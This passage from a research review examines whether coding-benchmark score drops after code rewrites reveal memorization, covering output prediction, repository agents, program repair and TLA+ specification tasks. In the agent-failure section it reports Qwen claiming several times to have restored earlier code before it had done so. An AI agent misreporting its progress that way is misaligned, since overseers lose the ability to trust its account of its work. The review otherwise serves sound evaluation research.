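Renaming also raised a few scores in Guan and colleagues' second task, translating Python programs from the CodeNet collection into Java. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini each gained about 2 points, while Llama 3.1 70B lost between 7 and 8.

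### Rewriting the structure

The largest published drops come from changes to code structure. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska unrolled loops by moving the last one or two iterations to after the loop. They report that this lowered GPT-5.2's score on LiveCodeBench from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3's from 100% to 29.6%. Converting `for` loops to `while` loops lowered their scores by 24.6 and 44.7 points, respectively.

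Scores may have fallen after loop unrolling because the tables counted programs that the tool could not unroll as failures. The nine models began with scores between 33% and 100%, and each kept between 24% and 33% of its score after unrolling. The proportions on CRUXEval are almost the same. A uniform loss of about 70% is what one would expect if only some three in ten programs contained a loop that the tool could unroll. Real confusion would presumably affect weak and strong models differently, and it would be remarkable if a model that traces 97 programs in 100 correctly could no longer do so because a loop ended one round early.

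Renaming fits this explanation, because nearly every program has a variable to rename and renaming was the only rewrite that didn't produce consistently large losses. The paper doesn't settle the question. Until someone recalculates the results using only programs that can be rewritten, the 70-point drops are weak evidence about the models.

Guan and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only the programs that a rewrite had changed, but this introduces a milder one. When `for` loops are rewritten as `while` loops, the score on the variants covers only the 306 CRUXEval programs that have a loop of this kind, while the original score seems to cover all 800. Suppose a model passes 50% of those 306 programs and 75% of the others. Its original score is about 65%. Even if the rewrite has no effect, the model scores 50% on the variants, and the table shows a drop of 15 points.

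On CRUXEval, converting loops lowered scores by 0.5 to 10.7 points. Replacing constants with simple arithmetic expressions, so that `5` becomes `7 - 2`, lowered them by 9 to 25 points, the largest drop for most models. This rewrite was applicable to 455 of the 800 programs. Part of the drop may come from the selection of programs, and part from the extra arithmetic, which adds a possible error at each constant. The arithmetic makes the task a little harder for every model, which is a drawback when using the rewrite to probe memorization.

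Scores fell further when rewrites were combined. When Guan and colleagues converted the loops, split the constants and randomized the names together, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 88.0% to 43.2% on the CodeNet translation task, while DeepSeek V3 fell only from 94.7% to 78.9%. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder ranked in order of size on the original CodeNet programs, but under one combination the smallest outscored the largest. However, CodeNet has only 200 programs, at most 100 of which suit a loop rewrite, so a few programs can change the ranking.

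They also deliberately contaminated a small model by training Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on CRUXEval. The training roughly tripled its score on the original benchmark but made almost no difference on variants with all three kinds of change. So a heavy rewrite can cancel the benefit of having seen the test, at least for a small model that learned the test by repetition.

*MutEval*, a tool built on HumanEval that changes either the English description or the code in a task, reports even larger losses in code generation. Across four models, changing the English lowered pass@1 by 8% to 18%, and changing the code lowered it to between 21% and 32%, less than half the original level. The developers describe their code changes as small and controlled, but such changes can still alter what the code does. If some did, the models may have been right to respond differently, so the result is useful here only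 as a contrast to the others.

### Working step by step

The results so far come mostly from models that answered immediately, and scores fall much less when models work through the program first. Lam and colleagues repeated their tests with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. They measured each drop as a share of the original score, so a fall from 60% to 45% counts as 25%. The combined structural changes lowered scores by 24.6% without intermediate steps and 14.6% with them. False hints lowered scores by 19.7% without the steps and 6.2% with them.

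Step-by-step reasoning helped least against false print statements, where the drop in scores shrank only from 23.6% to 19.6%. When a model tracing a program reaches the print statement, it copies the false message into its reasoning, which can cause errors in later steps. The published version of *CodeCrash* reports an average drop of 23.2% without step-by-step reasoning and 13.8% with it. Both averages include the false comments and hints, so they overstate the drop from equivalent rewrites alone.

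Telling DeepSeek V3 to ignore comments only partly restored its score. When it reasoned step by step, it scored 92% on clean LiveCodeBench programs and 70% when they contained false comments. The instruction raised the 70% to 82%. When the model answered directly, without reasoning first, the instruction raised its score by 2 points.

Reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, scored almost as well after structural changes. Lam and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. All of them scored above 93% on the original programs, and applying all three structural changes together lowered their scores by at most 1.8 points. One setting of o3-mini gained a tenth of a point on CRUXEval. The models used more tokens on the rewritten programs, however. On LiveCodeBench, for example, o3-mini at its high setting used about 1,100 tokens per original program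 and 2,600 per rewritten one.

A false text hint lowered o3-mini's score on LiveCodeBench by 19.6 points at low reasoning effort and by 28.4 points at high effort. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost only about a point each. On 4 of the 479 questions, however, QwQ-32B kept reconsidering an answer and produced more than 32,000 tokens. In one of these cases, it reached the correct answer early but ended by repeating "Hmm".

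Misleading comments can also raise scores. Lam and colleagues reversed the task, giving models an output and asking for an input that produces it. False comments then raised the average score by 4% when models answered immediately. Several inputs are usually correct, and the researchers suggest that the comments steered models toward easy ones that bypass part of the program.

The models in these single-answer tests date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models are much better at tracing code. The reasoning models' results suggest that simple rewrites of short programs may now lower the strongest models' scores very little, at least when they can reason before answering.

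### Agents in whole repositories

A coding agent is a language model that works in steps, reading files, editing them and running commands. The scaffold is the software around the model that provides its tools and runs the loop. Mahmud and colleagues tested two scaffolds. Mini-SWE agent, the simpler one, lets the model run shell commands and keeps everything in one growing history. OpenCode adds separate tools for searching and editing, and can pass parts of the work to subagents.

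They ran both scaffolds with four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. This makes 16 configurations, each a combination of scaffold, model and benchmark. In each configuration, the agent attempted every task 20 times on the original repository and once on each of the 20 variants.

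The drops were small. Agents solved fewer variants than originals in 13 of the 16 configurations, and in 6 of those 13 the difference was larger than run-to-run chance would readily explain. In the other three, scores rose by less than a point. The largest mean drop was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro.

| Scaffold | Benchmark | Originals solved | Mean drop over four models |
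|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent | SWE-bench Verified | 89.1% | 1.3 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Verified | 81.2% | 1.9 |
| mini-SWE agent | SWE-bench Pro | 76.4% | 1.9 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Pro | 79.3% | 3.7 |

Scores fell less with the simpler scaffold on both benchmarks, even on SWE-bench Pro, where it had scored lower on the original versions. The losses of individual models varied a lot between scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent and 5.5 with OpenCode, whereas MiniMax lost 2.7 with mini-SWE agent and 0.5 with OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, scaffold and task, not on the model alone.

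Three of the 26 SWE-bench Pro tasks account for about two-thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop, and on one of them its success rate fell by 50 points. Scores also rose on some tasks, and MiniMax with OpenCode did 55 points better on the variants of a task from the plotting library seaborn than on the original.

Successful attempts on SWE-bench Verified also cost more on the variants in every configuration, with increases ranging from 4.0% for Opus with mini-SWE agent to 22.9% for MiniMax with OpenCode. The number of steps rose by at most 9.9% there, so most of the extra money went on longer steps, with more text to read in each. Opus with mini-SWE agent took about 20% fewer steps on the variants but wrote more than twice as much in each one. On SWE-bench Pro, the cost rose by 9% to 13% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE agent.

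### What went wrong in the failed runs

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 complete records of agent runs, most chosen because something unusual had happened, so the records show what can go wrong but not how often.

Some agents noticed the tampering. MiniMax, working on the web browser qutebrowser, saw in the project's history that the latest change had introduced the odd code and restored the earlier version. Qwen decided to do the same on the plotting library Matplotlib, but claimed several times to have done it before it actually had. Other agents read altered code repeatedly without remarking on it.

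Planted decoys misled agents that searched by keyword. Opus searched the Open Library project for a term from the problem report and found several unused strings that the researchers had inserted. In other runs, agents spent effort tidying the strange code. For example, Opus simplified some of the always-true conditions in qutebrowser and included these edits in its fix, which gave it more chances to break something.

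The most instructive failure involved Kimi and the testing tool pytest. After Kimi's edit, one of the project's tests failed. The code covered by the test contained a string that the rewrite had split in two. The rewrite had not changed the program's behaviour, but Kimi blamed the split string for the failure instead of its own edit and submitted a wrong fix.

These failures don't require the agent to have memorized anything, since a developer who had never seen the project could also be misled by a decoy or blame the wrong line. Some of the variation was also unrelated to the rewrites. One problem report, for the forum software NodeBB, contradicted itself, and three models got stuck in loops trying to satisfy it.

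### Telling a small drop from luck

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with nothing changed. If it solves the original once and fails a variant once, the rewrite may not have caused the failure. The number of attempts needed to detect a drop of a few points can be calculated.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task. With 20 attempts on the original and 20 on the variants, chance alone moves the difference between the two success rates on that task by up to about 25 points in either direction, 95% of the time. A 10-point drop on a single task is therefore invisible. Averaging over 26 such tasks narrows the range to about 5 points. With only one attempt on each side, the range for the 26 tasks would be about 22 points, and even the largest drop that Mahmud and colleagues found would vanish in it. (Real tasks vary in difficulty, and an agent that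 nearly always succeeds on a task produces less noise, so the true ranges are somewhat narrower.)

In the single-task results, only 14 of 432 combinations of task and configuration showed a difference whose 95% interval excluded zero, and chance alone could produce about that many. The evidence for an effect comes from the averages and from the direction of the individual differences, as 144 combinations got worse and 79 got better.

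Mahmud and colleagues also had to decide whether to try a few variants many times each or many variants once. They worked out the answer from the two sources of noise. Let *p* be the agent's chance of solving a given variant. It differs from one variant to the next, with variance σ². For any one variant, the outcome of a single attempt also varies, with average variance ν. If the researchers can afford *R* attempts and spend *K* on each variant, the variance of their estimate is

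(*K*σ² + ν) / *R*

For a fixed total number of attempts, the error in the estimated average solve rate grows with *K*, the number of attempts per variant, so the best choice is one attempt on each variant. Repeating a variant gives a better estimate for that variant, but the researchers want to know about variants in general. For example, suppose that the agent solves half of the variants 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The variance between variants (σ²) is then 0.04, and the average variance between attempts on the same variant (ν) is 0.17. One attempt on each of twenty variants gives a typical error of about 10 percentage points, while five attempts on each of four variants give about 14.

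This method controls for the agent's luck and the choice of variants, but not for the choice of tasks. The intervals apply only to these 54 tasks, and because three of them account for two-thirds of the largest drop, another set could easily give a different figure. The researchers also picked tasks that Opus 4.5 had already solved, which left scores more room to fall than to rise.

### Why agents may lose less

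The mean drop across all 16 configurations was about 2 points, well below most of the drops in output prediction. Agents have some advantages over a model that must predict an output. Such a model has to track every value without running the code, and an unfamiliar name or an extra branch can cause an error that it never corrects. An agent can run the program, search for the definition of a confusing variable, and try another fix when a test fails. The problem report also stays the same when the code is rewritten, and it often contains most of what the agent needs to find the fault.

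But the agents also faced an easier test. The rewrites targeted about 7% of the lines, while Lam and colleagues changed every name in a program and Guan and colleagues altered every program they could. Each variant used 3 of the 14 rewrites, so only about one variant in five included any renaming, and that renaming covered only some local variables. Around two in five could include at least one of the two kinds of decoy. A planted string may therefore have made an agent fail on a variant that kept all its original names.

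The agents also ran on models released in late 2025 and 2026, while most of the output-prediction tests used older ones. To measure how much the tools themselves reduce the drop in scores, someone would have to test one model on the same rewritten programs with and without the ability to run them.

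## Are the drops larger on code the model has probably seen?

If memorization causes a drop, the drop should be larger on code in the model's training data than on other code. Companies rarely publish what they trained a commercial model on, so researchers have to estimate whether, and how often, each item appeared in the training data, usually from the item's age. A bug that programmers have discussed online for a decade has probably entered the training data many times, while one from just before the knowledge cutoff may have entered it once or not at all.

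### An old set of bugs and a newer one

De Koning and colleagues compared the drops on two collections of real Java bugs, keeping only bugs whose fix changes a single function. Defects4J, published in 2014, is the most widely used test for program repair tools. GitBug-Java was designed to limit contamination and contains bugs from January to October 2023.

They applied CodeCocoon's nine rewrites to each faulty function, then gave seven models the function, its documentation, one failing test and the resulting error trace, and asked for the cause of the bug and a repaired function. Each model received ten separate prompts for the original and ten for the variant. A prompt counted as a success if at least one repair compiled and passed all the project's tests. The three closed models offered five repairs per prompt and the four open models offered one, which makes the closed models look somewhat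 stronger than they would with the same number of repairs.

For each model, the table covers only the Defects4J bugs that it repaired at least once in their original form.

| Model | Bugs counted | Originals | Variants | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | 4.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | 5.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | 6.9 |
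| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | 16.0 |

All seven drops are statistically significant, and the results for some bugs changed completely. Claude 3.7 repaired one bug in jsoup, a library for processing web pages, in all ten attempts on the original code and in none on the variant.

The team tested only the three closed models on GitBug-Java. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o scored 0.3 and 1.8 points higher on the variants. GPT-4o mini dropped 8.7 points, more than it lost on the older bugs.

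Subtracting the drop on the newer bugs from the drop on the older ones gives a difference in differences. This removes any drop the rewrite would cause on all code, provided that drop is the same in both collections. The difference is 5.2 points for Claude 3.7, 5.8 for GPT-4o and −2.9 for GPT-4o mini, so two of the three models show the larger drop on older bugs that would be expected from memorization.

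### A drop that appears without any rewriting

The rule for choosing bugs causes some of the drop through regression to the mean. A model may have repaired a bug once in ten attempts by luck, and it will not be equally lucky on the variant.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of repairing each of 100 bugs on any attempt, and the rewrite makes no difference. In ten attempts per bug, it succeeds at least once on about 65 of them, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.65. The other 35 bugs score 0%, so the table excludes them. The model's roughly 100 successes all fall on the remaining 65 bugs, so its average on those originals is about 100 out of 650, or 15.4%. On the variants of the same 65 bugs, it succeeds at its true rate of 10%. The table then shows a drop of 5.4 points that comes entirely from the selection.

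The artificial drop is at most 10 points times the share of counted bugs that the model repaired exactly once. StarCoder2's average and the spread of its scores imply that it repaired about 25 of its 36 bugs exactly once, so selection alone would produce around 6 points of its 7.8-point drop. Selection alone can't explain Llama 3.1's drop, which exceeds the 10-point limit that would apply even if the model had repaired every bug only once. The closed models usually repaired a bug several times, so selection affects them less.

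The paper grew out of de Koning's (2025) master's thesis, *Metamorphic Testing for LLM-based Code Repair*, which used a fairer rule for excluding bugs. The thesis left out a bug only if each closed model scored 0% on both the original and the variant or 100% on both, so the rule treated the two versions alike. On the remaining 401 bugs, scores dropped by 2.5 points for GPT-4o, 3.1 for GPT-4o mini and 4.1 for Claude 3.7.

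Those averages cover different numbers of bugs, so the number of successful prompts lost is a better comparison. The thesis and the paper appear to report the same runs, because their totals match. GPT-4o lost about 140 successful prompts under the paper's rule and about 100 under the thesis's rule. The one-sided selection explains 28% of GPT-4o's drop, 23% of GPT-4o mini's and 18% of Claude 3.7's, so most of the drop on the older bugs remains after correcting for it.

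### What a few dozen newer bugs can show

The GitBug-Java results are much less certain because they are averages over only 37 bugs for Claude 3.7, 17 for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-4o mini. Between the originals and the variants, the number of successful prompts rose from 86 to 89 out of 170 for GPT-4o and from 252 to 253 out of 370 for Claude 3.7. It fell from 83 to 70 out of 150 for GPT-4o mini.

Random variation between attempts could move GPT-4o's average difference by about 7 points in either direction, and Claude 3.7's by about 5. Both models' scores could have dropped as much as on Defects4J without it showing up in such a small sample. According to the thesis, 37 of GitBug-Java's 52 single-function bugs also come from one project, the vehicle-tracking server Traccar, so a peculiarity of that code could shape the whole result.

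The models may have seen even the newer bugs in training. De Koning and colleagues put the knowledge cutoffs at October 2023 for the two GPT-4o models and about November 2023 for Claude 3.7, and every bug in GitBug-Java is from before then. The comparison is therefore between code with a lot of exposure and code with probably little. If the models trained on some of the newer bugs, the true effect of exposure would be larger than the comparison suggests.

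### Familiar files

Age is a rough guide to whether a model has seen a piece of code, so De Koning and colleagues also used likelihood. They followed Ramos, Mamede and colleagues (2024), *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, which averages the negative log-likelihood over all the tokens in the file that contains a bug. This requires the probability of every token, which isn't available for closed models, so they could calculate it only for the four open ones.

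For each model, the team ranked the bugs by how familiar the file was (lower values mean more familiar) and divided them into five groups. The drop was largest in the most familiar group for all four models. Within the more familiar half of the bugs, the rank correlation between familiarity and drop was 0.17 for Llama 3.1, 0.22 for Mistral, 0.30 for Gemma 2 and 0.40 for StarCoder2. A correlation of 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means a more familiar file always has a larger drop.

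These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ranks. StarCoder2's correlation is higher but not statistically significant, because it is based on so few bugs. Those for Llama and Mistral only just pass the usual threshold, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.049, and would not pass one adjusted for running four tests. The same analysis in the thesis, on a slightly different selection of bugs, found a significant correlation only for Gemma.

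For Gemma, Mistral and StarCoder2, the drop grew again among the least familiar bugs. Memorization can't easily explain this, because the models are least likely to have memorized these files. De Koning and colleagues attribute it to brittleness, meaning that a model unsure about a piece of code can be thrown off by any change to it. But if brittleness causes drops among the least familiar bugs, it probably causes some among the most familiar ones too, and the likelihood figures can't separate its effect from that of memorization.

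Boilerplate also scores as familiar even when the model has never seen it, and an average over the whole file is weak evidence of whether the model has seen the fix. Files of ordinary code might also contain easier bugs, so the model would have more successes to lose. De Koning and colleagues found the largest drops on the bugs that each model had repaired most reliably, although sorting bugs by their original score reintroduces some regression to the mean.

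Comparing projects gives better support for memorization. For Gemma, the bugs in Lang, Math and Codec, three widely used Java libraries, were highly familiar and showed large drops. Projects already in an earlier version of Defects4J also tended to be more familiar and to show larger drops than projects added later, as expected if the earlier projects' bugs had been in circulation longer.

Comparing models gives the opposite impression, because the largest drop in the table is for Llama 3.1, which shows only limited signs of memorization. Ramos and colleagues reached that assessment by searching common training collections for benchmark code and measuring how well models predicted it. They found strong signs of memorization in an older model, CodeGen-multi. Llama's drop is also almost twice that of Gemma, which the thesis describes as the most contaminated of the open models it tested. Llama's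 drop probably has more to do with brittleness, since the repair test used a small version that succeeded on only about a third of its attempts even on the original code.

### A bug that Claude repaired without understanding it

The thesis closely examines one bug, Lang-43, in Apache Commons Lang, a Java library that dates from 2002 and that many other projects use. The faulty function reads quoted text from a template, where two single quotes in a row stand for one literal quote. When the function reaches such a pair, it adds a quote to the output but doesn't move forward as it should, so the program reads the same quote again and keeps adding quotes until it runs out of memory.

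The fix is one line. Here is the repaired block, with a check for missing output left out:

```java
if (escapingOn && c[start] == QUOTE) {
    next(pos);   // the missing line
    return appendTo.append(QUOTE);
}
```

In the variant, the faulty block looks like this:

```java
if (isEscapingEnabled && QUOTE == c[beginning]) {
    return resultBuffer.append(QUOTE);
}
```

CodeCocoon also renamed the function and its other variables, turned its `for` loop into a `while` loop and swapped the sides of several comparisons.

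Claude 3.7 repaired the original in seven of ten attempts and the variant in none. In its explanations, it wrongly blamed a loop counter further down in all 20 attempts. On the original, it rewrote the code around that counter, and in six attempts it also added the missing step to the faulty block without saying why. It mentioned the real problem in only one attempt. On the variant, it changed the faulty block once, and that repair failed.

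De Koning concludes that Claude had memorized the fix to some extent. The model could also have copied the missing line from the function itself, which moves forward in the same way before it returns at a closing quote. However, the variant contains the same pattern under new names, so copying alone would not explain why the model added the line so much more often to the original.

De Koning chose Lang-43 because its result was striking. Claude 3.7's success rate changed significantly on thirteen Defects4J bugs, falling on ten and rising on three. With hundreds of bugs and only ten attempts on each version, chance will produce a few such changes in both directions. Lang-43 is good evidence that memorization can produce a drop, but it doesn't show how many of the other drops have the same cause.

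### Looking for the old answer, or for a sudden collapse

A test of memorization can also look for an answer that stays the same when it should have changed. *Demystifying memorization in LLM-based program repair via a general hypothesis testing framework* (Kong, Xie and Liu, 2025) uses a statistical test that starts by assuming the model has not memorized the bug, then looks for an event that would be very unlikely under that assumption. One way to do this is to mutate the buggy program so heavily that the original fix no longer belongs in it, then ask for a repair again. A model that still produces the original fix has probably recalled it.

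This avoids a weakness of ordinary drops, because a model that is confused by strange code has no particular reason to produce the old fix. The test is weaker, though, when a model with no memory of the bug could easily write the same fix. Many fixes just add a check for a missing value or change `<` to `<=`. A long and unusual fix is much stronger evidence of memorization.

Djiré and colleagues looked instead for abrupt failure, like GPT-4o's collapse on the Shakespeare poem. They ran eight open models on 19 benchmarks and changed each input at five levels of increasing strength. In code, they gave random names to more and more of the variables. They had another model paraphrase English descriptions more and more loosely. A task's sensitivity was the largest fall in performance from one level to the next. For example, if performance on a task goes 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.30, 0.25, the task's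 sensitivity is 0.50. If performance fell from 0.90 to 0.25 in four equal steps, the sensitivity would be only 0.16.

StarCoder's result on APPS, a collection of programming exercises, does look like memorization. The model's training data included APPS, and its sensitivity there was about 0.8, far above that of the other models. However, the training data also included CodeContests, another benchmark in the study, where the model's sensitivity did not stand out in the same way.

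The results on program repair are harder to reconcile with memorization. Defects4J, which researchers most often suspect of contamination, had a sensitivity of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for the other repair benchmarks. The highest values came from ConDefects, a newer benchmark built to avoid contamination. If sensitivity measured memorization, these results would mean that the models had memorized ConDefects more thoroughly than Defects4J.

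Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to repair the kinds of bug in Defects4J without memorizing particular ones. Another explanation they offer is that a model that has seen many copies of a program learns to tolerate changes to it. Such a model would still give the memorized answer after a stronger rewrite, and changing only variable names might not be enough to prevent this. Sensitivity is therefore hard to interpret. Low sensitivity could mean either no memorization or a great deal of it, and the researchers acknowledge that high sensitivity can come from gaps in what a model knows as well as from memory.

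Their findings seem to contradict those of De Koning and colleagues, who found clear drops on Defects4J and mostly none on newer bugs. But the two teams used different rewrites and different models. They also compared Defects4J with different benchmarks, and that choice strongly affects how large its drop looks.

### Asking for the answer without the program

Researchers can also test for memorization without transforming the code, by withholding information the model would need to work out the answer. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models the text of a problem report and the project's name, without showing them the code or a list of files, and asked which file the fix would change. On SWE-bench Verified, the models named a correct file in 60% to 76% of cases, with OpenAI's o3 scoring highest.

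The comparisons matter more than this figure, because a model may have learned a popular project's files without having been trained on the task. Accuracy was 57% to 71% on other SWE-bench tasks and 50% to 68% on mostly newer problems from the same projects. On problems from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, it was below 53%. The order was the same when the researchers left out problem reports that mentioned a file path.

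Some of the gap could have other causes. Annotators chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which may make the right file easier to guess. The projects also differ in size and layout. The good results on newer problems from the SWE-bench projects suggest that much of what the models have memorized is where things are in those projects, rather than particular fixes.

Liang and colleagues therefore also tested whether models had memorized the fixes themselves. They deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to write them again. On SWE-bench Verified, up to 35% of the five-token sequences in a model's answer matched the real code, compared with 18% on newer problems from the same projects. Because the projects are the same, familiarity with them is a less likely explanation for the difference. In another test, they supplied only the code that came before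 a change. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. However, a passage may be a single predictable line, and the researchers reported this test only for SWE-bench Verified, so there are no scores on unseen tasks for comparison.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, repeated the file-naming test with Claude 3.5 and 3.7, counting an answer as correct only if it included every file that the fix had changed. Given only the problem report, the models named every changed file for 63% to 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. They did so for 12% of tasks from BeetleBox, a collection that includes projects such as Ansible and LangChain, and for 8% to 19% of tasks from SWE-rebench, which adds new problems continuously.

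This sixfold gap between SWE-bench Verified and BeetleBox is partly due to the scoring. When one correct file was enough, the models scored 71% to 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 43% to 45% on BeetleBox. Fixes in BeetleBox evidently tend to change more files, so a complete list is harder to produce. When the prompt included a list of the project's files, Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file for 87% of the SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025 and 84% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The newer tasks were no harder with the list, so the model's advantage on SWE-bench Verified without it seems to come from memory, at least of how those projects are laid out.

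*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. In its tasks, an agent has to find a secret string, called a flag, hidden in a program. The researchers gave nine models only the task's description and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the complete flag for 2 of the 27 tasks (7.4%) from picoCTF, a competition for students. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each produced at least four consecutive characters of the flag for about a quarter of the picoCTF tasks. A model might guess four characters correctly, but a complete flag is almost impossible to guess. On the harder NYU-CTF tasks, no model produced a complete flag and partial matches were rare.

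### What a drop adds

A recall test can show that a model remembers something about a task, but not how much the memory helps. For example, remembering which file to change only saves an agent a few searches that it could have done anyway. The drop after the code is transformed measures how many tasks the model no longer solves, and it can also expose memories that a direct question would miss. Claude 3.7 never explained the fix for the variant of Lang-43, and its memory of the original became visible only when it was shown the familiar function.

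Benkraouda and colleagues tested both flag recall and the effect of changing the task text on the same tasks, and scores fell more where the models recalled less. They renamed the tasks and paraphrased the descriptions without changing the compiled programs, then reran three models. On picoCTF, where the models could recall flags, scores fell by at most 5 points. On NYU-CTF, where they recalled almost nothing, GPT-5's score fell by 30 points after renaming and 25 after paraphrasing. The score of Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for code, fell by 19 and 13 points, and that of Opus 4.7 fell by 8 in both cases.

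Regression to the mean could explain much of this. The researchers reran each model only on the tasks it had solved in a single earlier attempt, so every model started from 100%. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of these tasks, it will lose about 30 points on average when it retries them unchanged. Luck plays a larger part on hard tasks, and NYU-CTF is the harder benchmark. Rerunning the unchanged tasks would have shown how much of the drop came from the new wording.

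Researchers could learn more by combining the two kinds of test on each task. They could divide a benchmark into tasks whose solutions a model can reproduce without seeing the program and tasks whose solutions it can't, match the two groups for difficulty, and then rewrite the programs in both. A larger drop on the recalled tasks would be much better evidence of memorization than a larger drop on an old benchmark, but only experiments that control the training data can establish that the model learned those solutions by seeing them in training.

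## What do experiments with known training exposure show about the cause?

Outside researchers can't control what goes into a company's training data, but they can train an open model further on half of a benchmark and compare how renaming affects the two halves. Bisharat and colleagues did this in October 2026 with two open models. They also renamed the tasks for two commercial models and found that most of the drop in those models' scores came from the grading.

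### Renaming with a model checker

The team worked with specifications in TLA+, which describe a concurrent system by listing its variables, its possible starting states, the steps that may change the variables and the properties the system must satisfy. The model checker TLC explores every state that a small instance of the system can reach and reports any violation of those properties. This checks a renamed copy more thoroughly than a test suite that tries a handful of inputs.

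The team started from the 146 system specifications in TLA+-Bench, a benchmark drawn from public GitHub repositories. They replaced every author-chosen name with a random string. Each string was the same length as the original name because the TLA+ parser groups conditions by the column where they start. They then ran the parser and TLC on each renamed copy and kept the 111 specifications whose copies passed. The median specification had 11 renamed identifiers.

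In each task, the model reads an English description of the system and writes the specification without seeing the original. The descriptions mention some of the names, so the team had to change them there too. Replacing every match would have damaged the English, for example by turning "Lamport's Bakery algorithm" into "Lamport's Yodacz algorithm". The team left ordinary lowercase words alone unless the grader needed the new name.

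Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 each wrote five specifications for each version of each task. Opus 4.8's specifications passed 28.3% of the time on the originals and 18.2% on the variants, a drop of 10.1 percentage points (95% interval 5.0 to 15.7). GPT-5's pass rate fell from 9.2% to 7.0%. The usual interpretation would attribute about a third of Opus 4.8's success to memorization.

### Grading by name and by behaviour

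TLC looks up the properties to check by name, using a list in a configuration file. In 78 of the 111 tasks, this file contains at least one name that does not appear in the description. The earlier example in which `TypeOK` became `Octvcq` comes from one of these tasks, which describes a barrier where processes wait until all of them have arrived. A correct specification for such a variant fails whether or not the model has seen the original.

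On the 78 tasks with an unstated name, Opus 4.8's score fell from 11.3% to zero. On the other 33 tasks, it fell from 68.5% to 61.2%, and the interval for that drop (−2.4 to 18.2 points) includes zero.

The team then graded the same answers again with a program that ignores names. It works in three steps.

1. Match the variables and constants in the model's specification with those in the original, trying up to 60 further pairings if identical names don't work.
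2. Run the model's specification and check that the original allows everything it does, and that the original's properties hold.
3. Run the original and check that the model's specification allows everything the original does.

The last step is necessary because a system that never moves does nothing forbidden, so it could pass step 2.

To validate this grader, the team made 105 altered specifications that each reached a different number of states from the original. The grader rejected all 105 and accepted all 90 of the original specifications it could handle after renaming. The altered specifications were fairly easy to reject because TLC could already distinguish them from the originals.

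On those 90 tasks, Opus 4.8 dropped 10.4 points when graded by name (4.7 to 16.9) and 3.1 points when graded by behaviour (−0.9 to 7.3), so about 70% of its drop came from grading by name. In the barrier task, all five of Opus 4.8's answers to the variant failed when graded by name and passed when graded by behaviour. GPT-5 dropped 2.4 points when graded by name and 0.0 when graded by behaviour (−3.6 to 3.3), but it passed only 10.9% of the time on the originals, so it had little room to drop.

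The behaviour grader also rejects some correct answers, such as a specification that writes TRUE and FALSE where the original has 1 and 0. Grading by name can accept wrong answers, because TLC checks each property using the model's own definition. A model that defines `TypeOK` as "true" passes that check. Counting every answer that passed only by name as correct gives an upper estimate of 5.1 points for Opus 4.8's drop (0.4 to 10.2). A real drop of a few points is quite possible, but this experiment can't show whether it comes from memory or brittleness.

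The team also tested the commercial models for memorization by giving each one the first part of a published specification, with its repository and path, and asking for the rest. Opus 4.8 reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of the real file for 46 of the 111 specifications. But it also matched that many tokens in 25 of the renamed copies, which exist nowhere online, because TLA+ files share so much boilerplate. Under grading by name, renaming lowered scores by 8.7 points on the 46 tasks and 11.1 points on the others, so this sign of memorization did not predict the drop.

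### Two copies of each model

For the controlled experiment, the team randomly split the 111 tasks into groups of 55 and 56. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B on each group, pairing each specification with its English description. Both copies also trained on the same 292 other TLA+ tasks, and each made three passes over its training data. The team repeated the procedure with Gemma 4 31B. For every test task, each model had one copy that had trained on it and one that had not, and both copies attempted the original and the variant.

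As before, S and U are the pass rates with and without training on a task, and *o* and *v* mark the original and the variant. The drop on unseen tasks, U(*o*) − U(*v*), estimates the cost of new names. The difference in differences is the drop on seen tasks minus the drop on unseen tasks:

DiD = [S(*o*) − S(*v*)] − [U(*o*) − U(*v*)]

The same four terms in another order give

DiD = [S(*o*) − U(*o*)] − [S(*v*) − U(*v*)]

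These brackets are the gains that training produces on the original and on the variant, so the extra drop on seen tasks equals the part of the training gain that renaming removes.

This comparison is valid only if renaming would have reduced both copies' performance equally if neither had trained on the task. Assigning the halves at random makes that assumption reasonable. Both sides of the comparison also use the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty cancel out, whereas De Koning and colleagues had to compare one set of bugs with another.

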